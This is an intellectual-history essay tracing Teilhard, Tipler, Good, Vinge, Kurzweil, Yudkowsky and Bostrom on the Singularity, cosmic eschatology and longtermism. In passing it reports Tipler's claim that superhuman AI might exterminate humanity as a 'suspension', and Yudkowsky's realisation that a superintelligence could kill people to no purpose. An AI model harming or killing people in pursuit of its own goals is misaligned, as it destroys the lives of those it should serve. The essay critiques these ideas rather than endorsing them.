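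Tipler's argument assumes that a human being is a machine and the soul a program running on the brain, so that a different computer could run the same program. It also assumes that the universe is closed, meaning that it is finite and that gravity will eventually halt its expansion and pull everything back together. Finally, it assumes that life will last until the very end. He postulated this because he found it beautiful, and said that physicists have learned to prefer beautiful postulates. A visit to a Nazi death camp had strengthened his conviction that nothing is uglier than extermination. He dedicated the book to three relatives of his wife whom the Nazis had killed, and promised that their hope of resurrection would be fulfilled.

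From there the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligent machines leave the Earth in robot probes and, over billions of years, fill the universe.
2. The universe begins to contract. Its motion is chaotic, so small pushes can have enormous effects, and life uses them to steer the collapse. It has to prevent event horizons, boundaries that signals cannot cross, because these would cut the universe into parts that could no longer communicate.
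3. Life makes the universe collapse faster in some directions than in others. This produces differences in temperature, which can power computers much as they power a steam engine.
4. The computers perform an unlimited number of operations before the end.
5. They use a tiny part of this capacity to emulate everyone who ever lived, in surroundings where nobody needs to die again.

The fourth step requires infinitely many thoughts in a finite time. This is possible if each thought is faster than the last. If one takes half a second, the next a quarter of a second, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into a single second. Energy is the harder problem, because each irreversible operation on one bit uses at least *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a physical constant. If *P* is the power available at each moment, the number of operations before the end cannot exceed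 the integral of *P*/(*kT* ln 2) over the time remaining. As the universe shrinks, *T* rises without limit, so each operation needs more energy. Tipler claimed that the power from an uneven collapse would rise fast enough to make the total infinite anyway.

The fifth step, like Fedorov's scattered particles, raises the question of what makes the rebuilt person the one who died. Tipler describes a lecture in New Orleans in 1990 at which several hundred scholars of religion laughed at Thomas Aquinas for asking how God could resurrect a cannibal whose atoms all belong to other people. Tipler didn't laugh, because he thought Aquinas had found the central problem. He answers that a person is a pattern and not a set of atoms, so an exact emulation is the person. This answers Aquinas's question, but a computer could run the same pattern twice, and two people living separate lives can't both be the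 one who died.

Resurrecting the dead also requires finding each person's pattern, and nearly everyone who has died left no usable record of their brain. Tipler proposes emulating every possible state of the visible universe, a finite but enormous number, which would have to include the real past. The real dead would then wake up among vast numbers of people who had never existed.

### The accelerating universe

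In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the acceleration continues, the universe will never collapse, and Tipler's computers will lack the source of unlimited power that a collapse would provide. The closed universe was a respectable idea when he wrote, however. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick called it "arguably dominant" in a mailing-list post, *Re: Tipler's Conjectures* (2001).

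Tipler at first rejected the finding that the universe's expansion is accelerating. *Tipler & Omega in an accelerating cosmos* (Broderick, 2000) quotes a reply in which he granted that his theory was false if the astronomers were right, but concluded that they were wrong. He changed his position after more observations confirmed the acceleration. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024), he told the science journalist John Horgan that he had expected the universe to accelerate while contracting instead of while expanding, and called this the worst mistake of his life.

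Tipler now holds that life will end the acceleration of the universe's expansion. According to the post *Re: Tipler Weighs In*, future beings would reverse the process that created particles in the early universe, which would change the energy that drives the expansion. Tipler also says he can prove what he once only assumed. Black holes slowly evaporate, and he argues that if one ever finished evaporating, it would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. The universe must therefore collapse before that happens. Event horizons at the end would violate the law that entropy never decreases, so there can be none. Only intelligent life could remove them, so he concludes that it must survive to the end.

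Many physicists would reject the first step, because they think the information escapes as the black hole evaporates. Even a reader who can't judge the physics has reason to doubt the last step. If it were sound, the laws of nature would make it impossible for any war, plague or asteroid to wipe out all intelligent life. It is far more likely that one of the premises is wrong. Teilhard had similarly argued that humanity could not fail, because the universe would otherwise be absurd.

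The universe could still collapse, because nobody knows what drives the acceleration and no observation made today can show that it will last forever. But Tipler's theory also requires life to reach the whole universe in order to steer it, and most of the galaxies we can now see are already too far away for any spacecraft to reach unless the acceleration stops.

### What is left when the physics fails

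When Horgan asked whether AI might destroy us, Tipler replied that superhuman AI could exterminate humanity if it wanted to, but that he wasn't worried. He said such machines would know that they could resurrect us, so they would regard killing us as suspending our lives until they had sorted things out. He added that anyone who kills a person has a duty to resurrect them if possible.

This reassurance depends entirely on the physics. If the universe does not collapse and allow unlimited computing, suspending humanity means killing everyone. The promise to his wife's relatives depends on the same physics. When a moral view relies on a future event to excuse or make up for a present loss, a mistake about the event leaves the loss uncompensated.

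Other parts of this view don't depend on the Omega Point. Whatever happens to the universe in the far future, a person can think that death is bad, that murdered people deserved more life, and that it would be a tragedy if all life ended. Huxley had already shown that much of Teilhard's ideal also survives without the Omega Point. He still hoped for a more united and more varied humanity, as something people might or might not achieve.

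### How Teilhard reached writers on AI

Tipler told Horgan that his theory began with a 1979 paper by Freeman Dyson, one of several physicists who studied the far future of life, and that he chose the name "Omega Point" because his universe would end in a single point. But he knew Teilhard's work. He and the cosmologist John Barrow had discussed it at some length in a 1986 book and compared the final state of the universe with Teilhard's Omega. In 1994 he dismissed Teilhard's "radial energy", the inner force that was supposed to drive evolution upward, as a relic of the 1920s. His physics did not come from Teilhard, and he took much of his theology from German Protestants such as Wolfhart Pannenberg.

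The scholar of religion Oliver Krüger traces two routes from Teilhard to later writers on AI, one through Barrow and Tipler and the other through the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who applied Teilhard's account of converging minds to electronic communication. New Age authors then continued to spread the idea of a planetary mind for decades. Krüger thinks the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil inherited this idea when they imagined turning the cosmos into one thinking being.

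The evidence is good for the early links and thinner for the later ones. Transhumanists were certainly reading Tipler, since Broderick's posts appeared on one of their mailing lists. Kurzweil's stages of evolution resemble Teilhard's, but he doesn't say where he got them. Krüger himself cites research showing that people greeted the telegraph and the radio with similar hopes of a single harmonious community, and the telegraph came into use decades before Teilhard was born. Kurzweil could plausibly have drawn on a shared intermediary, but a writer surrounded by computer networks could also have thought of a planetary mind on his own.

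The idea in these visions that machines will settle the galaxy can't have come from Teilhard. He had considered the possibility of humans leaving the Earth, but he expected humanity to end on Earth.

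## The singularity, from I. J. Good to Ray Kurzweil and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose stages of evolution resemble Teilhard's, did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity". In writing on AI, the word usually means a supposed threshold at which machine intelligence passes ours and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. That definition combines three claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two. I. J. Good argued that intelligent machines would design better ones. Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could predict what would happen afterwards. Kurzweil argued that progress accelerates according to a law, which he used to work out a date.

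### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Kurzweil later used the passage as an epigraph without that condition.

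The argument doesn't settle how fast the process would go. Let *I* be the machine's intelligence on some scale, and suppose it improves itself at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *cI*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *c* is a positive constant. If *k* equals 1, intelligence grows like money at compound interest. If *k* is less than 1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, every doubling takes longer than the one before. If *k* is greater than 1, intelligence in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice would mean explosive growth until the machine reached a physical limit. The value of *k* depends on how much extra intelligence helps with AI research and on how much of the work has to wait for experiments, chips and electricity.

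Good's argument doesn't require a belief about God or the purpose of history. He enjoyed religious language, and predicted that "Man" would probably construct the deus ex machina in his own image. According to Gizmodo, he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. He began his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but by 1998, as James Barrat recounts in *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He could change his mind about the outcome without changing the argument, because the argument concerns only how capable the machines become.

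### Vinge's horizon

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed AI as one of four routes to such intelligence, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

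Vinge argued that humans try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection tries them out in the world, and that no animal could have foreseen where this would lead. His distinctive claim was that a superhuman mind would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals, so our models of the future would stop working. He said science-fiction writers had already met this problem when their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

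Vinge probably overstated how unpredictable life after the singularity would be. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Vinge himself wrote a good deal about life after the singularity, including the possibility that superhuman minds would keep human-like ones as components.

Vinge also thought the Singularity would come if it was possible, since a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. This is a claim about rivalry, which people can accept or doubt without believing in destiny. If he was wrong, he wrote, we would see computer hardware stop improving in the early 2000s because it had become too complicated to design, and nothing would ever "wake up".

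Vinge's Singularity fits the idea of an apocalypse poorly, because it completes no moral order. He expected the new era to be too different from ours for our ideas of good and evil to apply. But he knew the religious literature on the far future. He ended with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond our comprehension, and he cited Barrow and Tipler, who had discussed Teilhard, on living for as long as the universe lasts. Vinge used Barrow and Tipler's work only to describe the best outcome he could imagine, and his argument for the horizon doesn't depend on it.

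### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reasons that each stage of evolution, whether biological or technological, supplies better methods for producing the next. Success also attracts money, which speeds progress further. Any single technique eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it. As evidence, he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, even though engineers had moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

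He then extended the law from computers to progress in general. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) collected fifteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, by Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and others, and showed that the gaps between milestones shrink as they approach the present. This is much weaker evidence than the computer data. People remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list that gives the telephone and the personal computer separate entries, but the Cambrian explosion only one, will show acceleration whether or not progress sped up. Combining the fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias, because they all share it.

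Exponential growth has no natural threshold either. Kurzweil wrote that we were reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. He admitted that growth would remain finite and would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their minds. He therefore had to choose a date, and settled on 2045, when he projected that the computing power produced each year would be a billion times that of all human brains in 2005. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to match human abilities by 2029, and people to merge with it and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. He keeps the 2045 date in his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which The New Republic reviewed in *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*.

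The law doesn't depend on a religious premise. A reader could accept every graph and still think the trend is a disaster, because the graphs can't show that what evolution produces more of is worth having. Kurzweil, however, calls filling all matter with intelligence the "destiny of the universe", and in a 2003 interview with *What Is Enlightenment?* he supposed that this was an end in itself. Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quotes him calling the awakened universe about as close to God as he can imagine. Christians who believed in providence could expect history to move toward the good because God was directing it. Kurzweil expects much the same of evolution, although he grants that the Singularity will also make people better at destroying things.

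### Six epochs and Teilhard's stages

Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, thinks Kurzweil's six epochs match Teilhard's stages almost perfectly.

| Kurzweil's epochs | Teilhard's stages, as Wiley lists them |
|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | The Earth forms |
| Biology and DNA | Life develops |
| Brains | Minds develop in animals |
| Technology | Humanity appears |
| Technology merges with human intelligence | A layer of thought forms around the Earth |
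| The universe wakes up | Consciousness becomes cosmic, in Christ |

The first three rows prove little, since any history of the universe will put chemistry before life and life before brains. The stages paired in the fifth row begin at different times. Teilhard's layer of thought began to form when human beings first reflected on themselves, whereas Kurzweil's merger had barely begun in 2005. The endings in the last row also differ, since Teilhard expected thought to leave matter behind and rest on God, and Kurzweil expects it to turn matter into a computer.

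Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, says that Kurzweil took up Teilhard's work, but their ideas match neatly because Steinhart sorts Teilhard's into Kurzweil's six epochs. Wiley observes that *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions Teilhard in six hundred pages. Since *Wired* and several books had revived Teilhard in the 1990s, Wiley thinks Kurzweil must have known of him, and finds the omission significant. But the omission can't count as evidence of borrowing if a citation would have counted as well.

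Several people could have passed Teilhard's ideas on to Kurzweil. He opens his account of the epochs with a line from Marshall McLuhan, who drew on Teilhard, and he thanks Hans Moravec and Damien Broderick, who both knew Tipler's work. The idea of a universe that wakes up could plausibly have reached him through one of them. The only evidence that his six stages come from Teilhard is a resemblance, and Teilhard isn't the only possible source. Michael Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity*, compares Kurzweil with Hegel, who depicted humanity as the instrument through which spirit becomes conscious of itself. The idea that history accelerates didn't depend on Teilhard either. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before, and calculated that thought might reach its limit in 1921.

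### The Extropians

The Extropians turned these ideas into a movement. They were a mostly Californian group who gathered in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, whose name was meant as the opposite of entropy. They discussed life extension, cryonics, nanotechnology, free markets and copying minds into computers. Much of the discussion took place on a mailing list, where J. R. Molloy posted the text of Kurzweil's essay in February 2001 in case it vanished from the internet. Max More was also one of the expert readers of Kurzweil's 2005 book.

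More was hostile to religion, but in his essay *Transhumanism* (1990) he argued that it survives because it gives people meaning, and that a philosophy of unlimited self-improvement could do the same without faith. This is reoccupation in Hans Blumenberg's sense, except that More did it deliberately.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and raised in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago, joined the Extropians' list as a teenager. He had read about the Singularity in a book of Vinge's stories and decided to spend his life bringing it about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works toward it. Kurzweil later used the word more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

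In a long 1999 FAQ about the meaning of life, Yudkowsky had explained why the work mattered. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning, he argued, and human beings may not be clever enough to find out. If nothing has any value, it makes no difference what we do, so we can ignore that possibility when deciding how to act. If something has value, a superintelligence would be better than us at discovering it, and would then act on it. So, he concluded, people who don't know the meaning of life should build a superintelligence in the meantime.

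The argument goes wrong at the words "would then act on it", because a person can know exactly what a charity needs and still give nothing. It works only if there are moral truths that any sufficiently clever mind would discover, and if discovering them is enough to make that mind care. Yudkowsky no longer believed in God, but this argument gave him another reason to feel sure that things would turn out well.

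He abandoned it in stages, which he described in a series of blog posts in 2008. At first he allowed that there might be no objective values, in which case an AI could kill people to no purpose, and he began to design safeguards as a fallback. Later he came to see intelligence as the power to steer the world toward some target, and realised that this power doesn't ensure the target is good. He concluded that if his original plan had succeeded, he might have killed everyone.

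One of the posts, *Beyond the Reach of God*, uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine creatures evolving on a vast grid. The rules would determine everything that happened to them, however terrible, with no exception for suffering. He thinks our universe works the same way. Many people who stop believing in God still assume that some disasters are too awful to be allowed, as he once did. Teilhard and Tipler had openly defended that assumption when they argued that intelligent life could not die out before reaching its goal.

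Yudkowsky continued to accept Good's argument that machines might rapidly improve themselves, but came to see it as a reason for caution instead of haste. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a machine. A decade later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. His case is good evidence that belief in an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on faith in a good outcome.

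It is less clear that Yudkowsky got that faith from religion. In the 2008 posts he blamed it on overvaluing intelligence and on a childhood spent reading books that assumed technology was good. A critic could add that his later view still has an apocalyptic outline, with one decisive event and a few people who see it coming. But he no longer claims to know that the event will end well.

### Apocalyptic AI and the Rapture

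Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that the picture of the future in popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others comes from Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient authors felt like strangers in a world ruled by evil. They expected God to replace it soon with a pure kingdom, where the saved would live forever in glorified bodies. In the modern version, which Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI, the body oppresses us because we learn slowly, forget quickly and die. This version predicts that evolution will inevitably bring us into a virtual world, where minds copied into machines live forever and simulations bring back the dead.

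Geraci compares this with Japan. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, finds spiritual power in objects as well as people, and Shinto priests performed rituals to welcome some of the first industrial robots into factories. The roboticist Minoru Asada says that Japanese people tend to see things as friends or partners. The comparison adds some evidence beyond the resemblance alone, since a different religious background does go with a different attitude to robots. But Japan and America differ in many other ways, and other scholars might counter Geraci's examples with different ones.

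The thesis fits Moravec and Kurzweil best, and Geraci points out that Kurzweil has written of the need for a new religion. Kurzweil's religious education was unusually broad, however. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, sent him to a Unitarian church where the children spent six months on each of the world's religions. The thesis fits Good and Vinge badly, because neither promised salvation, and it fits the later Yudkowsky no better. Geraci wants readers to notice the religious content of these books and debate it openly, but he doesn't treat the parallels as a refutation.

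The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a narrower comparison, between Kurzweil and popular American evangelical writers. The closest match is Hal Lindsey, co-author of *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Lindsey taught that Christ would soon lift true believers into the sky in the Rapture. Seven years of tribulation would follow, then a thousand years of peace and finally a new creation. Cole-Turner notes that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect enormous changes to begin within a generation and to arrive in distinct stages that people can know in advance. He also likens the Rapture to a speculation Kurzweil takes from the futurist John Smart, that advanced civilizations fill their region of space with intelligence and then leave for a universe of their own making.

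Cole-Turner also describes how the two accounts differ. In Lindsey's, God brings about the end and technology mostly makes matters worse. In Kurzweil's, people start the process and superhuman machines complete it, so anything like God appears only at the end, as a product of evolution. This difference is the one Blumenberg draws between eschatology and progress. Cole-Turner points out a resemblance between the accounts but doesn't claim that Kurzweil took anything from Lindsey.

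### The evidence in late 2026

Defenders of Good's idea reply that an intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about cause and effect, and that it should be judged by evidence about machines. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, presents it this way, starting from the growing list of tasks at which computers surpass people. The reply defends Good's argument well, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's claim about the destiny of the universe, which no experiment could test.

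Part of Good's loop now exists. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, but people still do the rest. It is also unclear whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. If the gains come mainly from better algorithms, a machine could keep making them without waiting for a new factory, but if they depend on ever larger experiments, the supply of computing power would slow the process.

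## From Haldane and Bernal to Bostrom: the argument from the size of the future

Writers on the singularity mostly asked how soon machines might overtake us. Since the 1920s, other scientists had been asking how much life the universe could hold if people, or whatever comes after them, spread through it. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a moral argument on this kind of estimate. He argued that so many people could live in the future that, for a utilitarian, ensuring they get to live matters more than almost anything else. Much of the present case for longtermism is a version of that argument.

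### Haldane rewrites the Last Judgment

In "The Last Judgment", from *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) began by criticizing the Book of Revelation. He complained that it gives only the angels' side of the war. He also thought it got the scale wrong, because human wickedness might move a creator to wipe out one planet but hardly all the stars. So he wrote his own version, as a broadcast to children on Venus forty million years from now.

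In the story, people on Earth draw their energy from the tides, which slows the planet's rotation until the Moon begins to fall back toward it. They know this millions of years ahead, but they live in comfort for about three thousand years each, and most of them care less about the death of the species than about their own. A small minority breeds itself, over many generations, to survive the heat and thin oxygen of Venus, and loses its capacity for pity in the process. Then the Moon breaks up and kills everyone still on Earth. The Venusians are already planning for Jupiter, and hope that humanity's heirs will control all the usable matter in the galaxy before it dies. If they come anywhere near that, the narrator says, the end of the Earth was "an episode of entirely negligible importance".

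The narrator reaches this verdict because he values the single super-organism that the Venusians have become, not because he adds up lives. He says that "happiness does not summate", so ten million happy people are not a million times better than ten. Haldane himself called the Venusians' society a monstrous ant-heap, and put his own ideal somewhere between theirs and the Earth-dwellers'.

In the epilogue Haldane spoke in his own voice. The higher religions teach that people live well only by conforming to a plan greater than their own. If that is true, he wrote, we have a duty to work out how big the plan might be, "whether it be God's or man's". This is a clear case of reoccupation, since he keeps the religious question and leaves open whose plan answers it. He also wrote that humanity must either perish or prove that its destiny lies in eternity, and that the value of the individual is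 negligible compared with this destiny. Blumenberg feared this attitude in people who think they know the goal of history.

### Bernal and the wasted sunlight

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the physicist J. D. Bernal (1929) mentioned Haldane as an advocate of improving people by altering heredity. Bernal considered this method too slow and preferred to replace most of the body with machinery. He also considered the energy available in space, pointing out that even if people used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would still waste all but one two-billionth of the Sun's output.

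His remedy was to live in space, in hollow globes ten miles across, each housing perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would multiply and compete for sunlight until some left for other stars. A star burns its energy as fast as its bulk allows, so the settlers would turn the stars into efficient heat engines. With careful management, Bernal thought, the universe could stay alive many millions of millions of times longer than otherwise. By then its inhabitants might be minds linked by radio, with no organic matter in them. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

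Bernal knew he was replacing a religious idea. As religion gives way to science, he wrote, the soul's paradise "fades before the Utopian future of the species". He was wary of this, and called desires the most delusive guides to prediction. Near the end of the book, he wrote that even the least religious people keep at the back of their minds some superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the universe without their help. Eighty years later, Geraci said something similar about popular books on AI.

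### Dyson's endless life on a finite budget

In *Time Without End*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) worked out whether life could last that long. He hoped to hasten the day when eschatology would be a respectable science "and not merely a branch of theology". Steven Weinberg, another physicist, had written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems. Dyson replied that nobody can calculate the far future of the universe without including what intelligent beings will do to it, and that this raises the question of what they will want.

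Dyson looked for a way for life to survive in an ever-expanding universe, where the prevailing view was that it must freeze. He supposed that a creature rebuilt to live at a lower temperature *θ* would think more slowly, at a rate proportional to *θ*, and would use power in proportion to *θ*². Each thought then takes energy proportional to *θ*, so colder creatures get more thoughts out of the same fuel.

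However, the power that a cold body can radiate falls as *θ*³, faster than its power use, so eventually it can't get rid of its waste heat. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, staying awake for a fraction of the time proportional to *θ* and continuing to shed heat while it slept. The total amount of experience is proportional to ∫*θ*² d*t*, and the total energy to ∫*θ*³ d*t*. If life lets its temperature fall as *t*<sup>−*α*</sup>, with *α* between 1/3 and 1/2, the first integral is infinite and the second is finite. By Dyson's estimate, a society as complex as present humanity could think forever on the energy the Sun gives out in a few hours.

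He found no such escape in a collapsing universe, which Tipler's later argument required. His result for an expanding universe also assumes that consciousness depends on how the matter in a brain is arranged, so that it could move into other materials. If consciousness depends on the matter itself, life needs warmth and liquid water, and ends when the fuel runs out. Dyson adopted the first view as a working hypothesis because, he said, he was a philosophical optimist.

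### Ćirković draws a practical lesson

By the late 1990s astrophysics had a branch called physical eschatology, which studies the far future of stars, galaxies, the universe and the life in it. In 2002 the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* that the field ought to affect what people do now.

He imagined a civilization that sees no reason to hurry because its astronomers believe it has unlimited time. Then new observations show that the expansion of its universe is accelerating, as astronomers had recently found ours to be. Distant galaxies will become permanently unreachable. Dyson's scheme fails too, because an accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, around 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees above absolute zero, and nothing can cool below it without spending energy. Life can still last an extremely long time, but not forever,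 and every star whose light goes unused depletes a limited supply of energy.

Ćirković measured the loss in observer-moments, brief slices of one observer's experience. If *N*(*t*) observers exist at time *t*, and each has on average *σ*(*t*) such moments per unit of time, the total over the civilization's history is ∫*N*(*t*)*σ*(*t*) d*t*. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the paper, he conjectured that intelligent communities tend to maximise this total, other things being equal, but admitted that this was highly uncertain.

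He then estimated what humanity loses by waiting. The stars of our local supercluster, the group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, radiate enough energy in a century to process about 5 × 10<sup>70</sup> bits of information. Ćirković assumed that a future civilization could use a tenth of this. He divided by 10<sup>23</sup> bits, Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being, and concluded, with three exclamation marks, that each century of delay loses 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> human lifetimes.

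The number is too large by a factor of billions, because Dyson's 10<sup>23</sup> bits is what a person processes in one moment of consciousness, about a second. An eighty-year life contains some 2.5 billion seconds, so the corrected figure is about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> lifetimes per century. That is still far more people than have ever lived, and the error doesn't affect Ćirković's conclusion that colonization should start early.

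The texts and reference lists show how these authors are connected. Dyson ended his paper with lines from Haldane's earlier book *Daedalus*, but did not cite Bernal. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Ćirković reports that Haldane and Bernal both inspired Dyson, and lists them with Teilhard as forerunners of the field. He also suggests that the novelist Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* influenced Bernal. That can't be right, because Bernal's book came out first. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*, Bernal influenced Stapledon, who acknowledged it. Ćirković cited Dyson, Tipler and Bostrom in his 2002 paper, and thanked Bostrom for discussions. Bostrom cited that paper in 2003 and thanked Ćirković for comments. Bostrom also cited Vinge, Kurzweil and Moravec, but not Dyson, Haldane or Bernal.

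Haldane therefore connects to Bostrom only through intermediaries, although most of the links are documented. The religious material disappears along the way, and Bostrom's paper contains no theology. Haldane argued with Revelation, and Dyson still enjoyed quoting the astronomer Thomas Wright, who reasoned in 1750 that an infinitely active creator would have filled endless space with worlds.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

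*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with suns lighting and heating "empty rooms". Bostrom repeats Ćirković's estimate but makes his own because he thinks Ćirković's assumes too much, since no known technology could use all that lost energy.

The local supercluster contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Futurists had sketched computers that could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second using the energy of one star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people alive at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> fewer per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person, Bostrom offered a lower figure. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, each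 second of delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

This looks like an overwhelming case for speed, and Ćirković had taken it that way. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, because a civilization can also fail to reach the stars at all. Suppose that good lives could continue at a steady rate for *T* years, and that the chance of getting that far is *p*. The expected value is proportional to *pT*. If waiting *d* years would raise the chance to *p* + *Δ*, the expected value becomes proportional to (*p* + *Δ*)(*T* − *d*). Waiting is better whenever

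*d* < *ΔT* / (*p* + *Δ*).

Galaxies last for billions of years. With *T* at one billion and *Δ* at one percentage point, the right-hand side is at least ten million years, and nearly twenty million if the chance of success starts at one half. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

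The number of people cancels out of the inequality because delay and disaster both lose the same kind of lives. Safety would still take priority over speed if Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> were cut to a few billion. The enormous numbers matter only when someone compares reducing existential risk with a different kind of good, such as curing malaria.

Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction in 2003 would have taken about forty years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. They also have a reason to want faster progress. If there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive could survive to enjoy vastly longer and better lives, slow progress might deprive those people of that chance. These utilitarians would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the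 deaths from old age that a delay would bring.

### Five premises and their critics

The claim that reducing existential risk should come before everything else depends on many more assumptions than the comparison of safety with speed, which needs fairly few. Its defenders usually hold that people can reach enormous resources, that those resources can support minds, that future lives count as much as present ones, that the value of lives adds up, and that people today can change the outcome.

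The claim about resources comes from the tradition of Bernal and Dyson. The argument would still hold if, as a sceptic might object, travel between stars never proves practical or other civilizations have got there first. Derek Parfit noted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. If ten billion people lived on it throughout that time, for a century each, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, nearly a million for every person born so far. Estimates that include settling other stars are many orders of magnitude larger.

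Bostrom's larger figure depends on something like Dyson's hypothesis that a mind is an arrangement. If simulated brains have no experiences, a supercluster full of them would have no people in it, and anyone who had moved into a computer to get there would have killed themselves. The lower figure avoids this problem by counting only biological humans. But living bodies are much harder than software to send to another star, so anyone who denies that simulated brains can have experiences should also be more doubtful about settling space.

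The idea that future lives have equal value predates these arguments. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which people exist cannot affect the value of their happiness. He thought a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about the living, except that our effects on it are less certain. Critics answer that people owe more to their families and contemporaries, and that economists routinely discount the future. Parfit replied that uncertainty and economic growth may justify discounting money, but not well-being. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to accept. The appeal to families is stronger, but it doesn't explain why a stranger alive today should count for more than a stranger born later.

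Bostrom's suggestion that his conclusion could survive some discounting holds only if the discount rate falls toward zero over time. At a constant 1% a year, the whole future, however long it lasts, is worth about as much as a hundred undiscounted years at today's level of value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of a year or two instead of ten million years.

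The rule for adding up lives also comes from Sidgwick, who held that a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Haldane's Venusian would have disagreed, and so do many philosophers. Parfit showed that the rule leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Others deny that anything is lost if a happy person never comes to exist.

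Bostrom answers that it is enough if some significant part of what is valuable can be added up. Parfit pointed out that extinction would also end the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which people can care about without counting how many people would live. These replies support the belief that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, but they don't justify the arithmetic, because a person who mainly values art and science has no figure like 10<sup>38</sup> to weigh against a malaria programme.

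The remaining claim is that people today can change the outcome. Bostrom said that even the slightest effect on the probability would be enough, and this is the part of his argument most open to criticism. Nobody can trace the effects of an action over a million years. If a large enough prize justifies any gamble, it also justifies spending everything on a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the galaxy, and most people think reasoning that leads there contains a mistake. The argument also assumes a "time of perils", meaning that the danger will fall to a very low level once we get through the present period. Defenders reply that some of the work doesn't require foreseeing the next million years. Astronomers, for example, have already found the great majority of the asteroids large enough to threaten civilization. This reply works well for asteroids but less well for dangers that nobody has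 yet seen.

### Greaves and MacAskill's general case

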